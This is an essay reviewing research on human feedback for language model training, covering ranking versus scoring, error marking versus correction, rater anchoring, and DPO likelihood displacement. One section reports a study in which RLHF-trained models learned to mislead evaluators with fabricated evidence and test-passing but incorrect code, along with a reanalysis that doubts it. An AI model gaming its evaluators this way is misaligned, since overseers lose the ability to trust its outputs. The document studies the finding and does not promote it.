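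There is little direct evidence of yes-bias in this setting. About 80% of the human ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected were above the midpoint, and people gave many perfect 7s, while GPT-3.5 gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of answers. The researchers took the high scores to mean that the answers were good. They may be right, but without planted faults we can't tell whether the answers were good or the raters were generous. The order in which answers appear seems to matter little. The Nvidia raters chose the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but their helpfulness scores also favored the second answers, which may have been slightly better.

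*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides more striking evidence of shallow comparison. Fifty crowdworkers on Prolific chose between pairs of answers and then explained each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had picked a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

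The experiment shows that a fluent written justification is poor evidence of a careful choice. The 91% figure isn't an error rate for labels, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary data collection. The explanation page also showed only one answer, which made the swap harder to spot. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

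Wu flipped some labels at random to test how bad labels affect a reward model. With 10% flipped, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% flipped labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than flipping the 30% with the largest. This is worrying if, as seems likely, careless raters err mostly on close pairs. As more labels were flipped, the reward model's scores also tracked answer length more closely.

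### Length, polish and confidence

A rater in a hurry could treat length or other surface cues as signs of quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while leaving the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the added features (−0.12), while a strong reward model's choices correlated clearly positively with them (0.36).

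The researchers trace this to the training data. When only one answer in a training pair used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They describe these choices as human, but the collection combines several datasets, and language models labelled some of them. The formatted answers may also have been better in other ways. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for length, with chosen and rejected answers both averaging 49.5 words. The evidence that raters favour longer answers is weaker than the evidence that reward models do. But a reward model can learn a strong preference from a modest tendency in its labels, so even a small bias among raters is worth measuring.

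Persuasive arguments may be a bigger problem than formatting. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's arguments for or against an answer systematically changed how plausible people found it.

### Models that learn to convince

A rater's weaknesses matter more once a model trains against them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with an approval task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without being told which was which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the correct answer from two options to a question about a long passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

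| Task and reward used in training | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the rise. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full test suite but passed the few tests evaluators wrote. Before RLHF, evaluators approved wrong outputs about as often as they made mistakes overall (43%, 41% and 31% in the three rows), so a general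 bias toward approval doesn't explain the rise either.

A later reanalysis casts serious doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

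Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward climb while correctness fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the original pattern did not return. They didn't rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human study.

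I think the human data are still a valid measure of how people respond to persuasive wrong answers, but they are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. Wen and colleagues also tested only approval, and they say that other kinds of feedback might work better.

### The case for ranking

Comparing items is faster than scoring them, at least when the items are short. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which people did one or the other. Comparing took 27% to 56% less time in every experiment and produced fewer errors in six of the seven. Two of the experiments had no correct answers, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers. The speed advantage probably shrinks for long outputs, because a rater has to read two answers to make one comparison and could have rated both after the same reading.

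Longer rankings also take more effort. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) asked six trained raters to pick the best of five summaries, and later to rank as many of the top ones as they liked. Ranking took longer, and agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. The raters were also using a new interface, and agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity accounts for some of the drop.

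Ranking needs no writing skill, so more people can be raters. Its supporters often also say that people can judge work they could not have produced. This is clearly true for matters of taste. Someone who can't write a good poem can still say which of two they prefer, and that preference is what the developer wants to know.

Where there is a right answer, the claim that judging is easier than producing depends on whether the rater has a practical way to check. In Wen and colleagues' study, the students could run the programs but still misjudged 31% of those written by the model before RLHF. The readers were wrong 41–43% of the time, not much better than chance, but they had only three minutes, far too little to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Other people with no time limit had supplied the correct answers, so the task was hard mainly because of the deadline. The study didn't ask the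 evaluators to write the programs or answer the questions unaided, so it doesn't show whether judging was easier for them than producing.

Developers' hiring suggests that they don't rely on people to judge technical work they couldn't produce themselves. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree to compare answers in science and mathematics, and work experience in software engineering to compare code. Being able to produce something also doesn't guarantee being able to judge it well. Most crowdworkers could write a passable summary, but Gooding and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowdworkers' judgements of summaries did not correlate with those of experts.

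Comparing outputs can help raters notice factual errors. If one paragraph gives the Eiffel Tower's opening year as 1889 and the other gives 1899, the rater knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to look it up. Raters get no such warning when they approve single outputs, or when both paragraphs give 1899, which may well happen if they come from the same model.

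## Marking errors compared with correcting them

The closest direct comparison of marking and repair is the 2020 translation experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues.

Ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, each received €100 to work on English sentences from TED talks that a neural model had translated into German. Each rater corrected 100 translations, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two tasks for each of a final 100. They saw the English original next to one translation at a time and could not use dictionaries.

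| Measure | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Self-consistency (alpha) | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Sentences left untouched | 26% | 0.3% |

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one and required 42 more clicks and keystrokes. Per character, correcting required twenty times as many actions. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters, talks and sentence lengths, correcting took 42 seconds longer. These differences are large, but much smaller than the "several orders of magnitude" stated in the paper's conclusion.

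Every rater did the correcting task before the marking task. Practice may have made the marking faster, though probably not five times faster, and fatigue may have made it less careful.

The agreement figures also need caution because they come from one short extra talk and compare only the share of words each rater marked or changed in a sentence. Two raters who marked different words could agree perfectly if they marked the same share. Alpha also depends on how much the sentences differ from each other. If most sentences have only one or two marks, a small difference between raters lowers alpha a lot, which may explain part of the gap between the tasks.

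When raters could choose, they marked 62% of the time. Yet six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting, even though marking earned them more per hour at a flat fee. The most common policy they described was to correct when words needed inserting or moving, and to mark when a word was wrong, which saved them finding a replacement. But on the sentences that all of them saw, their choices agreed no better than chance. This gives little support to the earlier idea that a rater's choice of task is informative about the output.

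### Too many edits and too few marks

Raters corrected all but 3 of the 1,035 sentences they were asked to correct, but marked no errors in 273 of the 1,042 they were asked to mark. The two sets of sentences had similar automatic quality scores, so the difference comes mostly from the task. Raters also changed more than twice as many words as they marked.

Kreutzer and colleagues attribute much of this to over-editing. In one example, the model translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald", using a word for "thick" that doesn't suit forests. A rater rightly changed it to the word for "dense", but also replaced "Es war" ("it was") with the wordier "Es handelte sich um". If a developer turns this repair into a preference pair, the pair will also penalize "Es war", which was fine.

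Raters who mark errors can't highlight a word that is missing from the translation. The translation of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife" left out "ordinarily", and raters had no way to record the omission. They had the same difficulty with wrong word order, and asked for a way to mark both. Some of the unmarked sentences may therefore contain errors that raters saw but couldn't mark.

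Raters may also notice errors that they could mark but don't. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had people mark errors in translations and then score the translations. The researchers planted nonsense in some of them, such as ending a sentence about a postponed meeting with "squirrels are never". Raters working without AI help marked only 56% of the planted passages, but they scored the intact version higher in 86% of cases. Luck would produce some of those higher scores, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

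A much larger experiment tested whether having to supply a correction changes what people flag. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. All the workers had to say whether each figure was right, and a randomly chosen half also had to enter the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong. This is close to the clean test described earlier, although the outputs were single numbers.

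Workers who had to supply the correct value flagged fewer figures, so they let more wrong figures pass but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent. Having to supply the value therefore made workers more reluctant to flag figures without making them more accurate. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that raters check more carefully when they have to produce something.

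The duty to correct led to more changes among the translators and fewer among the crowdworkers. One plausible reason is the effort each change took. In Beck and colleagues' task, pressing "correct" finished the item, while objecting meant searching the table for another number. A translation can nearly always be reworded without looking anything up, and students told to correct it may have felt that they should change something. Both the effort of checking and the urge to change something would apply to the Eiffel Tower paragraph, so a repair task could easily produce a smoother version that still contains the wrong year, 1899.

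### Errors that survive correction

Kreutzer and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in the corrected translations. They call it the "telephone game" effect when a rater fixes a more obvious problem in a sentence but leaves in an error that doesn't make the translation less fluent. In one case, the model had changed the name of a program from "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the rater left the wrong name in even though the correct one was in the English sentence on the screen.

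In another case, a speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The model's output treated "today" as the time when the speaker was looking. The rater rewrote most of the sentence and changed "today" to "daily", which preserved the misreading.

Missing context causes errors that more care would not fix. The model translated "I am a nomadic artist" into German with the masculine word for "artist", but the speaker was a woman. Raters had not seen the video of the talk, so they had no way to know this.

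The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not count how often such errors survived. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) did so in *QE4PE*. They planted 13 critical errors in machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. In one abstract, they removed the "no" from "no significant differences were found". Twenty-four professional translators then corrected the texts. Some saw plain text, while others saw highlights on words that might be wrong.

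Without highlights, translators fixed only 44% of the planted errors. Half of the translators restored the missing "no", one in six fixed a pair of swapped numbers, and none fixed any of three wrong acronyms. With highlights, translators fixed 60–63% of the planted errors. Only six people worked in each condition, so these percentages are rough, but they show that experienced professionals can return a text with serious errors. The study had no group that only accepted or rejected the translations, so we can't tell whether such a group would have missed more.

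Attention explains only part of the problem. One type of highlight, based on the translation model's uncertainty, covered all 13 errors in both languages, yet translators who saw it still missed 40% of them. It also covered 16–20% of the text, much of it correct, so translators had good reason to distrust it. Most translators who saw highlights said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors, although the counts suggest they did.

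Highlights may also change how much people edit. The English–Italian translators who saw them changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while the English–Dutch translators who saw them changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences explain this, but each condition had only three translators per language, so personal habits could also explain both results.

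In simpler tasks, too, errors of meaning are harder to catch than slips. Crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definition of an emissions category.

### When the output anchors the rater

The rater may have overlooked "Caboano", or may have anchored on it, taking the translation's spelling as the default. To separate these explanations, researchers need a group that never sees the suggestion. Studies of pre-filled labels have such groups.

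In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, either unaided or with a language model's suggested labels.

| Result with GPT-4's suggestions | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five applied | 8% | 28–38% |
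| GPT-4's accuracy, graded on the people's labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 combines the share of GPT-4's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4's apparent improvement came entirely from grading it on answers it had influenced. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this influence. The suggestions didn't save time, though workers who saw them had to answer one extra question per quote.

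Choosing themes is subjective, so some workers may have recognised good labels they would otherwise have missed. The experiment still shows that agreement can rise because everyone has seen the same suggestion. This matters for repair, since raters who all leave "Caboano" in place agree perfectly. But seeing the same suggestion doesn't explain why agreement was higher for correcting than for marking, because raters saw the machine translation in both tasks.

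Professional translators are better at resisting bad suggestions, though not consistently. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave them translations with errors already marked, including false marks added to correct passages, and asked them to edit the marks. On average, the translators kept 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English texts and 25% in English–German texts, but one translator kept 79%.

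Despite this, marks from automatic systems improved the translators' work. They brought the translators' annotations closer to the researchers' best available standard, a set of human annotations that had been reviewed a second time. The marks mainly helped by exposing missed errors. Even translators who reviewed their own earlier marks added new ones, equal to 30–41% of the earlier number. A first round of marking evidently misses many errors, so a developer should be as cautious about assuming that unmarked words are correct as about assuming that unedited words are.

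Zouhar and colleagues also found a benefit from having a system based on GPT-4 mark some errors first. Raters then marked 71% of the planted nonsense, compared with 56% unaided, even though the system's marks never covered it. But the system's marks also raised the number of errors per passage from 0.45 to 1.63, close to the system's own 1.51, and lowered the average score from 82 to 77 out of 100. Zouhar and colleagues emphasise that time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. Since the system supplied many of those marks, time per passage is a better measure of the time saved, and it fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

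One precaution against anchoring is to collect people's own judgements before showing them the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to classify speakers from what they say, revealed a language model's labels only after annotators had chosen theirs. Comparing the two sets of labels turned up examples that people had overlooked. Raters have to see an output to repair it, but a developer could ask them when the Eiffel Tower opened before showing them the paragraph.

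### What the marks and corrections taught the models

Kreutzer and colleagues used both kinds of label to train the translation model further. With corrections, the model learned to imitate the corrected sentences. With markings, it learned from its own translations by maximising

$$L = \sum_t \delta_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the English sentence, $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of the translation, and $\delta_t$ is 0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. Training therefore makes unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely, but gives no indication of what should replace a marked word.

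| Labels used for training | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All markings | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 43.5 |

Collecting one fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as collecting all the markings. For equal effort, training on markings gave a higher BLEU score than training on corrections, but the two tied on METEOR, which, like BLEU, compares a translation with a human reference. The researchers suspect that over-editing moved the corrected sentences away from the references and so lowered the scores of the model trained on them.

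Three bilingual raters also compared translations from each retrained model with those from the starting model, leaving out identical ones. They preferred the model trained on corrections to the starting model in 49% of cases, and the model trained on markings in 43%. Per sentence, corrections probably improve a model somewhat more than markings do, but not five times more.

The paper reports that markings became more efficient than corrections after about 20,000 seconds (5.5 hours) of annotation. This is hard to reconcile with its average times, which imply that marking the entire set took only about three hours. The effort-matched comparison in the table is better evidence for markings.

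It is also unclear how much the location of the marks helped. When the researchers gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked or corrected, the models scored 24.5 with markings and 24.6 with corrections. The share of wrong words in a sentence seems to have been nearly as useful as their location.

### Marked spans against pairwise preferences

Knowing where errors are could matter more in longer outputs. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, first tested this without collecting new labels. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model. Average toxicity (for the worst of four outputs per prompt) fell from 0.192 to 0.081 when the classifier scored the text after each sentence, and to 0.130 when it scored only the finished text.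 Since the classifier was the same, the difference came from showing the model where the problem was.

Their main experiment used human labels on long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with Wikipedia passages to check against. Fifteen crowdworkers, selected through a qualification task with about 70 submissions, marked the errors in single answers and, in a separate task, compared four answers in all six possible pairs. Each task took about 6 minutes per question and paid about $1.65, whereas writing an answer from scratch had taken about 15 minutes in the project that created the questions.

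The 6 minutes included much more than highlighting. According to the instructions in the appendix, workers classified each wrong span, pointed to the passage that contradicted a false statement, and listed missing information. They then rewrote the answer, fixing everything they had found with as few changes as possible. Marking alone must have taken less time, but the paper doesn't report how much less. Classifying errors also added time in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), where translation raters took a median of 38 seconds per paragraph when they recorded each error's type and severity, and 29 seconds when they recorded only severity.

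Comparing was still much faster, at about 1.5 minutes per answer against 6. The 15-minute figure also probably understates how long the feedback would take in practice, because workers could see a human-written reference answer, which developers usually don't have.

Two workers independently marked 300 of the answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed in 83% of cases on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, in 92% on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim, and in 85% on whether the answer was incomplete. About half of the sentence parts had an error and three quarters of the answers were incomplete, so the 83% and 85% figures correspond to alphas of roughly 0.65 and 0.6. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement for pairwise comparisons but give no figure.

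These alphas are far above the 0.20 for marking translations. The workers had passages to check against, and the researchers screened the workers and sent them comments throughout. These alphas also measure agreement on whether a sentence contains a certain kind of error, which is easier to judge than the share of its words that are wrong, the measure used for translations.

The researchers trained three reward models, one for each kind of error. Two gave +1 or −1 to each sentence or part of a sentence, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. They then trained one language model on a weighted sum of these rewards and another on a single reward model fitted to the workers' preferences.

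The same workers compared the two models' answers to 200 new questions. Overall, they preferred the model trained on detailed feedback 61 times and the other 49 times, with ties in the rest. That difference could easily be chance. The result for completeness was clearer, with 39 wins against 19, and the model trained on detailed feedback also made fewer factual errors. It was also more accurate and complete than a model trained on written answers to all the training questions, although it was trained on only about a quarter of those answers.

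The reward models trained on detailed feedback were right 70–78% of the time, compared with 57% for the one trained on preferences, but they were predicting different things. About two thirds of the sentences used to train the factual model contained no factual error, so a model that always predicted "no error" would be right about that often.

Because the two kinds of feedback cost the same, this result is useful evidence that detailed labels can compete with preferences, but it doesn't isolate the value of marking. The language models also differed in how many reward models they had and when they received rewards. The clearest advantage in the human evaluation came from the completeness reward model, which relied on repairs in the form of rewritten answers. To build it, the researchers matched each rewritten answer and four of the model's own answers to sentences in the Wikipedia passages,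 then ranked the four by how many of the rewritten answer's matching sentences they also matched.

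## Training on outputs that raters have repaired

A developer with an original output $y$ and a repaired version $y'$ can train a model to imitate $y'$, treat the two as a preference pair, or turn the size of the edit into a score. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) worked out what each use assumes about the person editing in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They wrote about users who fix a model's draft email or code for their own purposes, but their formulas apply equally to raters paid to repair outputs.

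### Three uses of one repair

Imitation ignores the original. Given $n$ prompts $x_i$ with repaired outputs $y'_i$, the developer adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

In the Eiffel Tower example, the model becomes more likely to write the paragraph with 1889 in it. But raters often improve an output only partly, and the model can then also imitate the errors they left in.

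Treating the two versions as a preference pair assumes less, namely that $y'$ is better than $y$. With DPO, each output gets the score

$$s_i(y) = \beta\left[\ln \pi(y \mid x_i) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_i)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen earlier copy of the model and $\beta$ sets the scale. The developer then puts $s_i(y'_i)$ and $s_i(y_i)$ into the Bradley–Terry loss as the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs.

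To use the size of the edit, the developer counts the smallest number of words that someone must insert, delete or replace to get from $y$ to $y'$. A second model $f$ learns to predict this cost from the prompt and the original output. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x, y) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

so that its outputs need little editing but it doesn't stray far from the earlier copy. The version that Misra and colleagues analysed replaces $f$ with the highest cost consistent with the data, in case $f$ underestimates the cost of unfamiliar outputs. That is impractical to compute in general, and they did not run it.

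This method discards the rater's text and keeps only how much they changed, which is a poor measure of how bad the output was. The Eiffel Tower paragraph has 34 words, so correcting the year gives a penalty of 1/34, or 0.03 per word. Changing "built it for a world's fair" to "constructed it for an international exhibition" replaces four words and gives a penalty of 0.12, although it fixes nothing. An output that the rater didn't change gets no penalty, so any errors they missed are treated as correct.

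### What the editor has to get right

The theory rests on an assumption about how people edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a person given $y$ turns it into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model. Then

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Misra and colleagues show that pairs of original and repaired outputs can follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which justifies using DPO on them. This requires people to make each edit and its reverse in proportion to how likely the ideal model is to write the resulting versions. For example, if the ideal model is nine times as likely to write a paragraph with 1889 as the same paragraph with 1899, people must change 1899 to 1889 nine times as often as they change 1889 to 1899.

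Paid raters could easily break this assumption. Suppose a paragraph is equally good with or without a certain sentence. Deleting the sentence takes a second and writing it takes a minute, so raters will delete it much more often than they add it. A model trained on these pairs will learn that the shorter paragraph is better.

The theory also assumes that the person has at least some probability $\gamma$ of producing the best possible output, whatever they start from, whereas coactive learning only requires the user to deliver part of the possible improvement. Under this assumption, one round of editing shrinks the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal ones to at most $1-\gamma$ of what it was, so with $\gamma = 0.25$, up to 75% of the distance could remain. The guarantee for imitation therefore includes an error that collecting more repairs won't remove. The guarantee for preference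 pairs has no such term, but it requires the pairs to cover the kinds of output the trained model might produce. Using the edit size works best when the cost is a simple function of the output.

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO on summaries and emails, with a language model simulating the user. The user had a hidden list of style preferences for each type of source text, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. Thorough users edited drafts to satisfy the whole list, while partial users edited for only a few preferences, picked at random each time. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then had thorough users edit 200 new drafts. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The ratio can exceed 1 because users may add text.

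| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

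Partial edits made imitation less effective, as the theory predicts. On summaries they removed nearly all of its benefit, although that result varied a lot between training runs. DPO didn't depend on thorough editing in the same way, but on thoroughly edited summaries it did worse than no training at all. Combining the two objectives was by far the best method for summaries but gave no advantage for emails. Switching, which tries each trained model on live users and increasingly favours the one whose drafts need the least editing, was never the best method but never did very badly. The pattern held when a different language model simulated the user at test time.

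No people took part in the experiment, and the edits concerned style. It doesn't show how the methods handle a one-digit correction, or how either method compares with rankings that took the same effort.

### Corrected answers about images

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used human corrections to train a model, Muffin, not to describe things that weren't in an image. They chose repair because raters struggled to rank long answers with different flaws, and because ranking two wrong outputs doesn't provide the right answer. Muffin is long out of date, but the experiment shows how hard it is to isolate the value of repair.

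Raters corrected Muffin's answers to 1,400 prompts, many of which asked for descriptions of images. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Yu and colleagues then trained Muffin on the pairs with a variant of DPO that gives the corrected words more weight. It replaces the log-probability of each output with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \ln p(y_t) + w \sum_{\text{corrected}} \ln p(y_t)\right]$$

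where $p(y_t)$ is the probability of word $t$ given the words before it, $w$ is 5, and $N$ is the number of unchanged words plus five times the number of corrected ones. In the Eiffel Tower paragraph, the year would get 13% of the total weight instead of 3%.

Corrections cut the model's hallucination rate by 34.8%, but this headline figure covers only errors about objects, such as mentioning a chair that isn't there. The table shows the percentage of answers that people judged to contain each kind of error.

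| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Ordinary question answering only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Question answering, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Question answering, then corrections with the weighted loss | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Before using the corrections, Yu and colleagues had trained the model on an existing set of short human answers to questions about images. That step alone lowered the overall error rate from 74.7% to 65.1%, which was half of the total fall. But it didn't reduce errors about objects, so the 34.8% reduction seems to come from the corrections.

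The evidence for the weighted loss is much weaker. The test had only 146 answers, so the difference between 57.5% and 55.5% is three answers. The weighted loss did better on positions and worse on numbers.

Yu and colleagues also compared their corrections with 2,200 rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Training on 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as training on all the rankings, but the two datasets also had different prompts, raters and outputs. The corrections targeted Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings compared answers collected for LLaVA-RLHF. The comparison also doesn't account for labeling time. The 200 corrections contain roughly 530 separate fixes, and each answer probably took longer to correct than to rank.

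### Why nearly identical pairs can backfire

Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a better output and a worse one into three parts: what people actually prefer, irrelevant features that happen to correlate with it, and random variation in wording. Two independently written answers differ in all three ways. A careful repair removes most of the random variation, so the model can learn which change made the text better.

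DPO pushes the model towards the repaired text and, with equal weight, away from the original. The two Eiffel Tower paragraphs are identical up to the year, so the pushes on those words cancel exactly. At the year, training makes 1889 more likely and 1899 less likely. The words after the year are also identical, but they follow different years, so the pushes on them only nearly cancel.

DPO can make the repaired output less likely, because it rewards the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities rather than the probability of the better one. Suppose the log-probabilities of the repaired and original paragraphs start at −40 and −41 and end at −45 and −50. The gap has grown from 1 to 5, so the loss has fallen, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the repaired paragraph. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

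This can happen with the words after the year. Suppose the model gives the next word a probability of 0.9 after 1889 and 0.8 after 1899. Training changes the word's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the score rises by 0.1 units in the repaired paragraph and falls by 0.2 in the original. The contexts are so alike that both changes affect the same internal features, and the net effect is to make a good word less likely. This is a simplification, since the model can tell the two years apart, but it shows why similarity between the paragraphs is a risk.

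*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports the idea that training on one text also affects similar texts. In one experiment, a training step that raised the probability of a preferred answer also raised that of a slightly altered version, such as one with synonyms swapped in. A repaired output is a slightly altered version of the original, so training that lowers the original's probability is likely to lower the repair's too. *DPO-Shift* (2025) gives a similar explanation and proposes weakening the part of training that lowers the rejected output's probability.

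Displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to good paraphrases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that it can also go to the opposite of what the developer wants. When they trained a small model to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers, over 70% of which contained two refusals. The share of requests the model refused fell from 74% to 33%.

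It is less clear how much of the danger comes from shared wording. Pal and colleagues, in *Smaug* (2024), suggested that pairs separated by few edits cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by sorting the pairs in two large preference datasets by edit distance and training on different slices. Edit distance did not predict which slices caused displacement, but a measure of how similar the model's internal representations of the two outputs were, relative to the size of the preferred output's representation, did. Pairs that scored high on this measure often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one, so repairs that cut a lot of text might be riskier than repairs that change a digit. But these datasets contain separately generated answers, not repairs, so the test doesn't show what happens with one-digit corrections.

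Experiments with repaired outputs have had mixed results with DPO. Yu and colleagues trained a model on nearly identical pairs with ordinary DPO, and it improved. In Misra and colleagues' experiment, models trained with DPO, with or without imitation, tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions before scoring. DPO alone failed on thoroughly edited summaries, while adding imitation, which directly raises the probability of the repaired text, gave the best result. Displacement would explain this, but Misra and colleagues did not check for it.

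Razin and colleagues found that adding an imitation term also stopped the fall in refusals, but that discarding the most similar pairs worked better. Discarding them is unattractive to a developer who has paid for repairs, because small, precise corrections may be among the first pairs removed. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still describes DPO as tending to push the probabilities of both outputs towards zero and looks for alternative objectives that avoid this.

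Meta combined repair with ranking, which reduced its reliance on nearly identical pairs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), raters compared two answers and sometimes edited the better one, which produced the order edited > chosen > rejected. The edited answer can then form a pair with the rejected answer, which is very different, as well as with the answer it came from. Meta trained only on pairs in which raters had called one answer better or significantly better. Because this filter depends on quality rather than on how much the wording differs, it could keep a pair in which the only change is a corrected year.

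When teaching Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine, Meta had raters compare two possible messages and edit one only if both had major problems, since ranking them would then be of little use. The conversation continued from the chosen or edited message, so later steps didn't build on a bad one. Meta also trained the model on synthetic examples first so that raters had fewer edits to make. This shows that a large developer considered edits worth paying for in these cases, but not how much they improved the model.

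### Separating the people who find faults from those who fix them

Nvidia collected repairs on a larger scale and had different people comment on the answers and edit them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, hired more than 7,000 raters in over 80 countries and regions. Three to five raters each wrote 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful an answer was and why. The researchers sent the three comments that agreed most on helpfulness to the editors, who revised the answer accordingly. This produced usable edits for about 14,500 answers.

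The researchers excluded two groups of answers from editing. Editors could not meaningfully improve answers that most raters called perfectly helpful, and answers that most raters called not helpful needed rewriting from scratch. Repair therefore suits outputs of middling quality, and a dataset of repairs will contain little information about the best and worst outputs.

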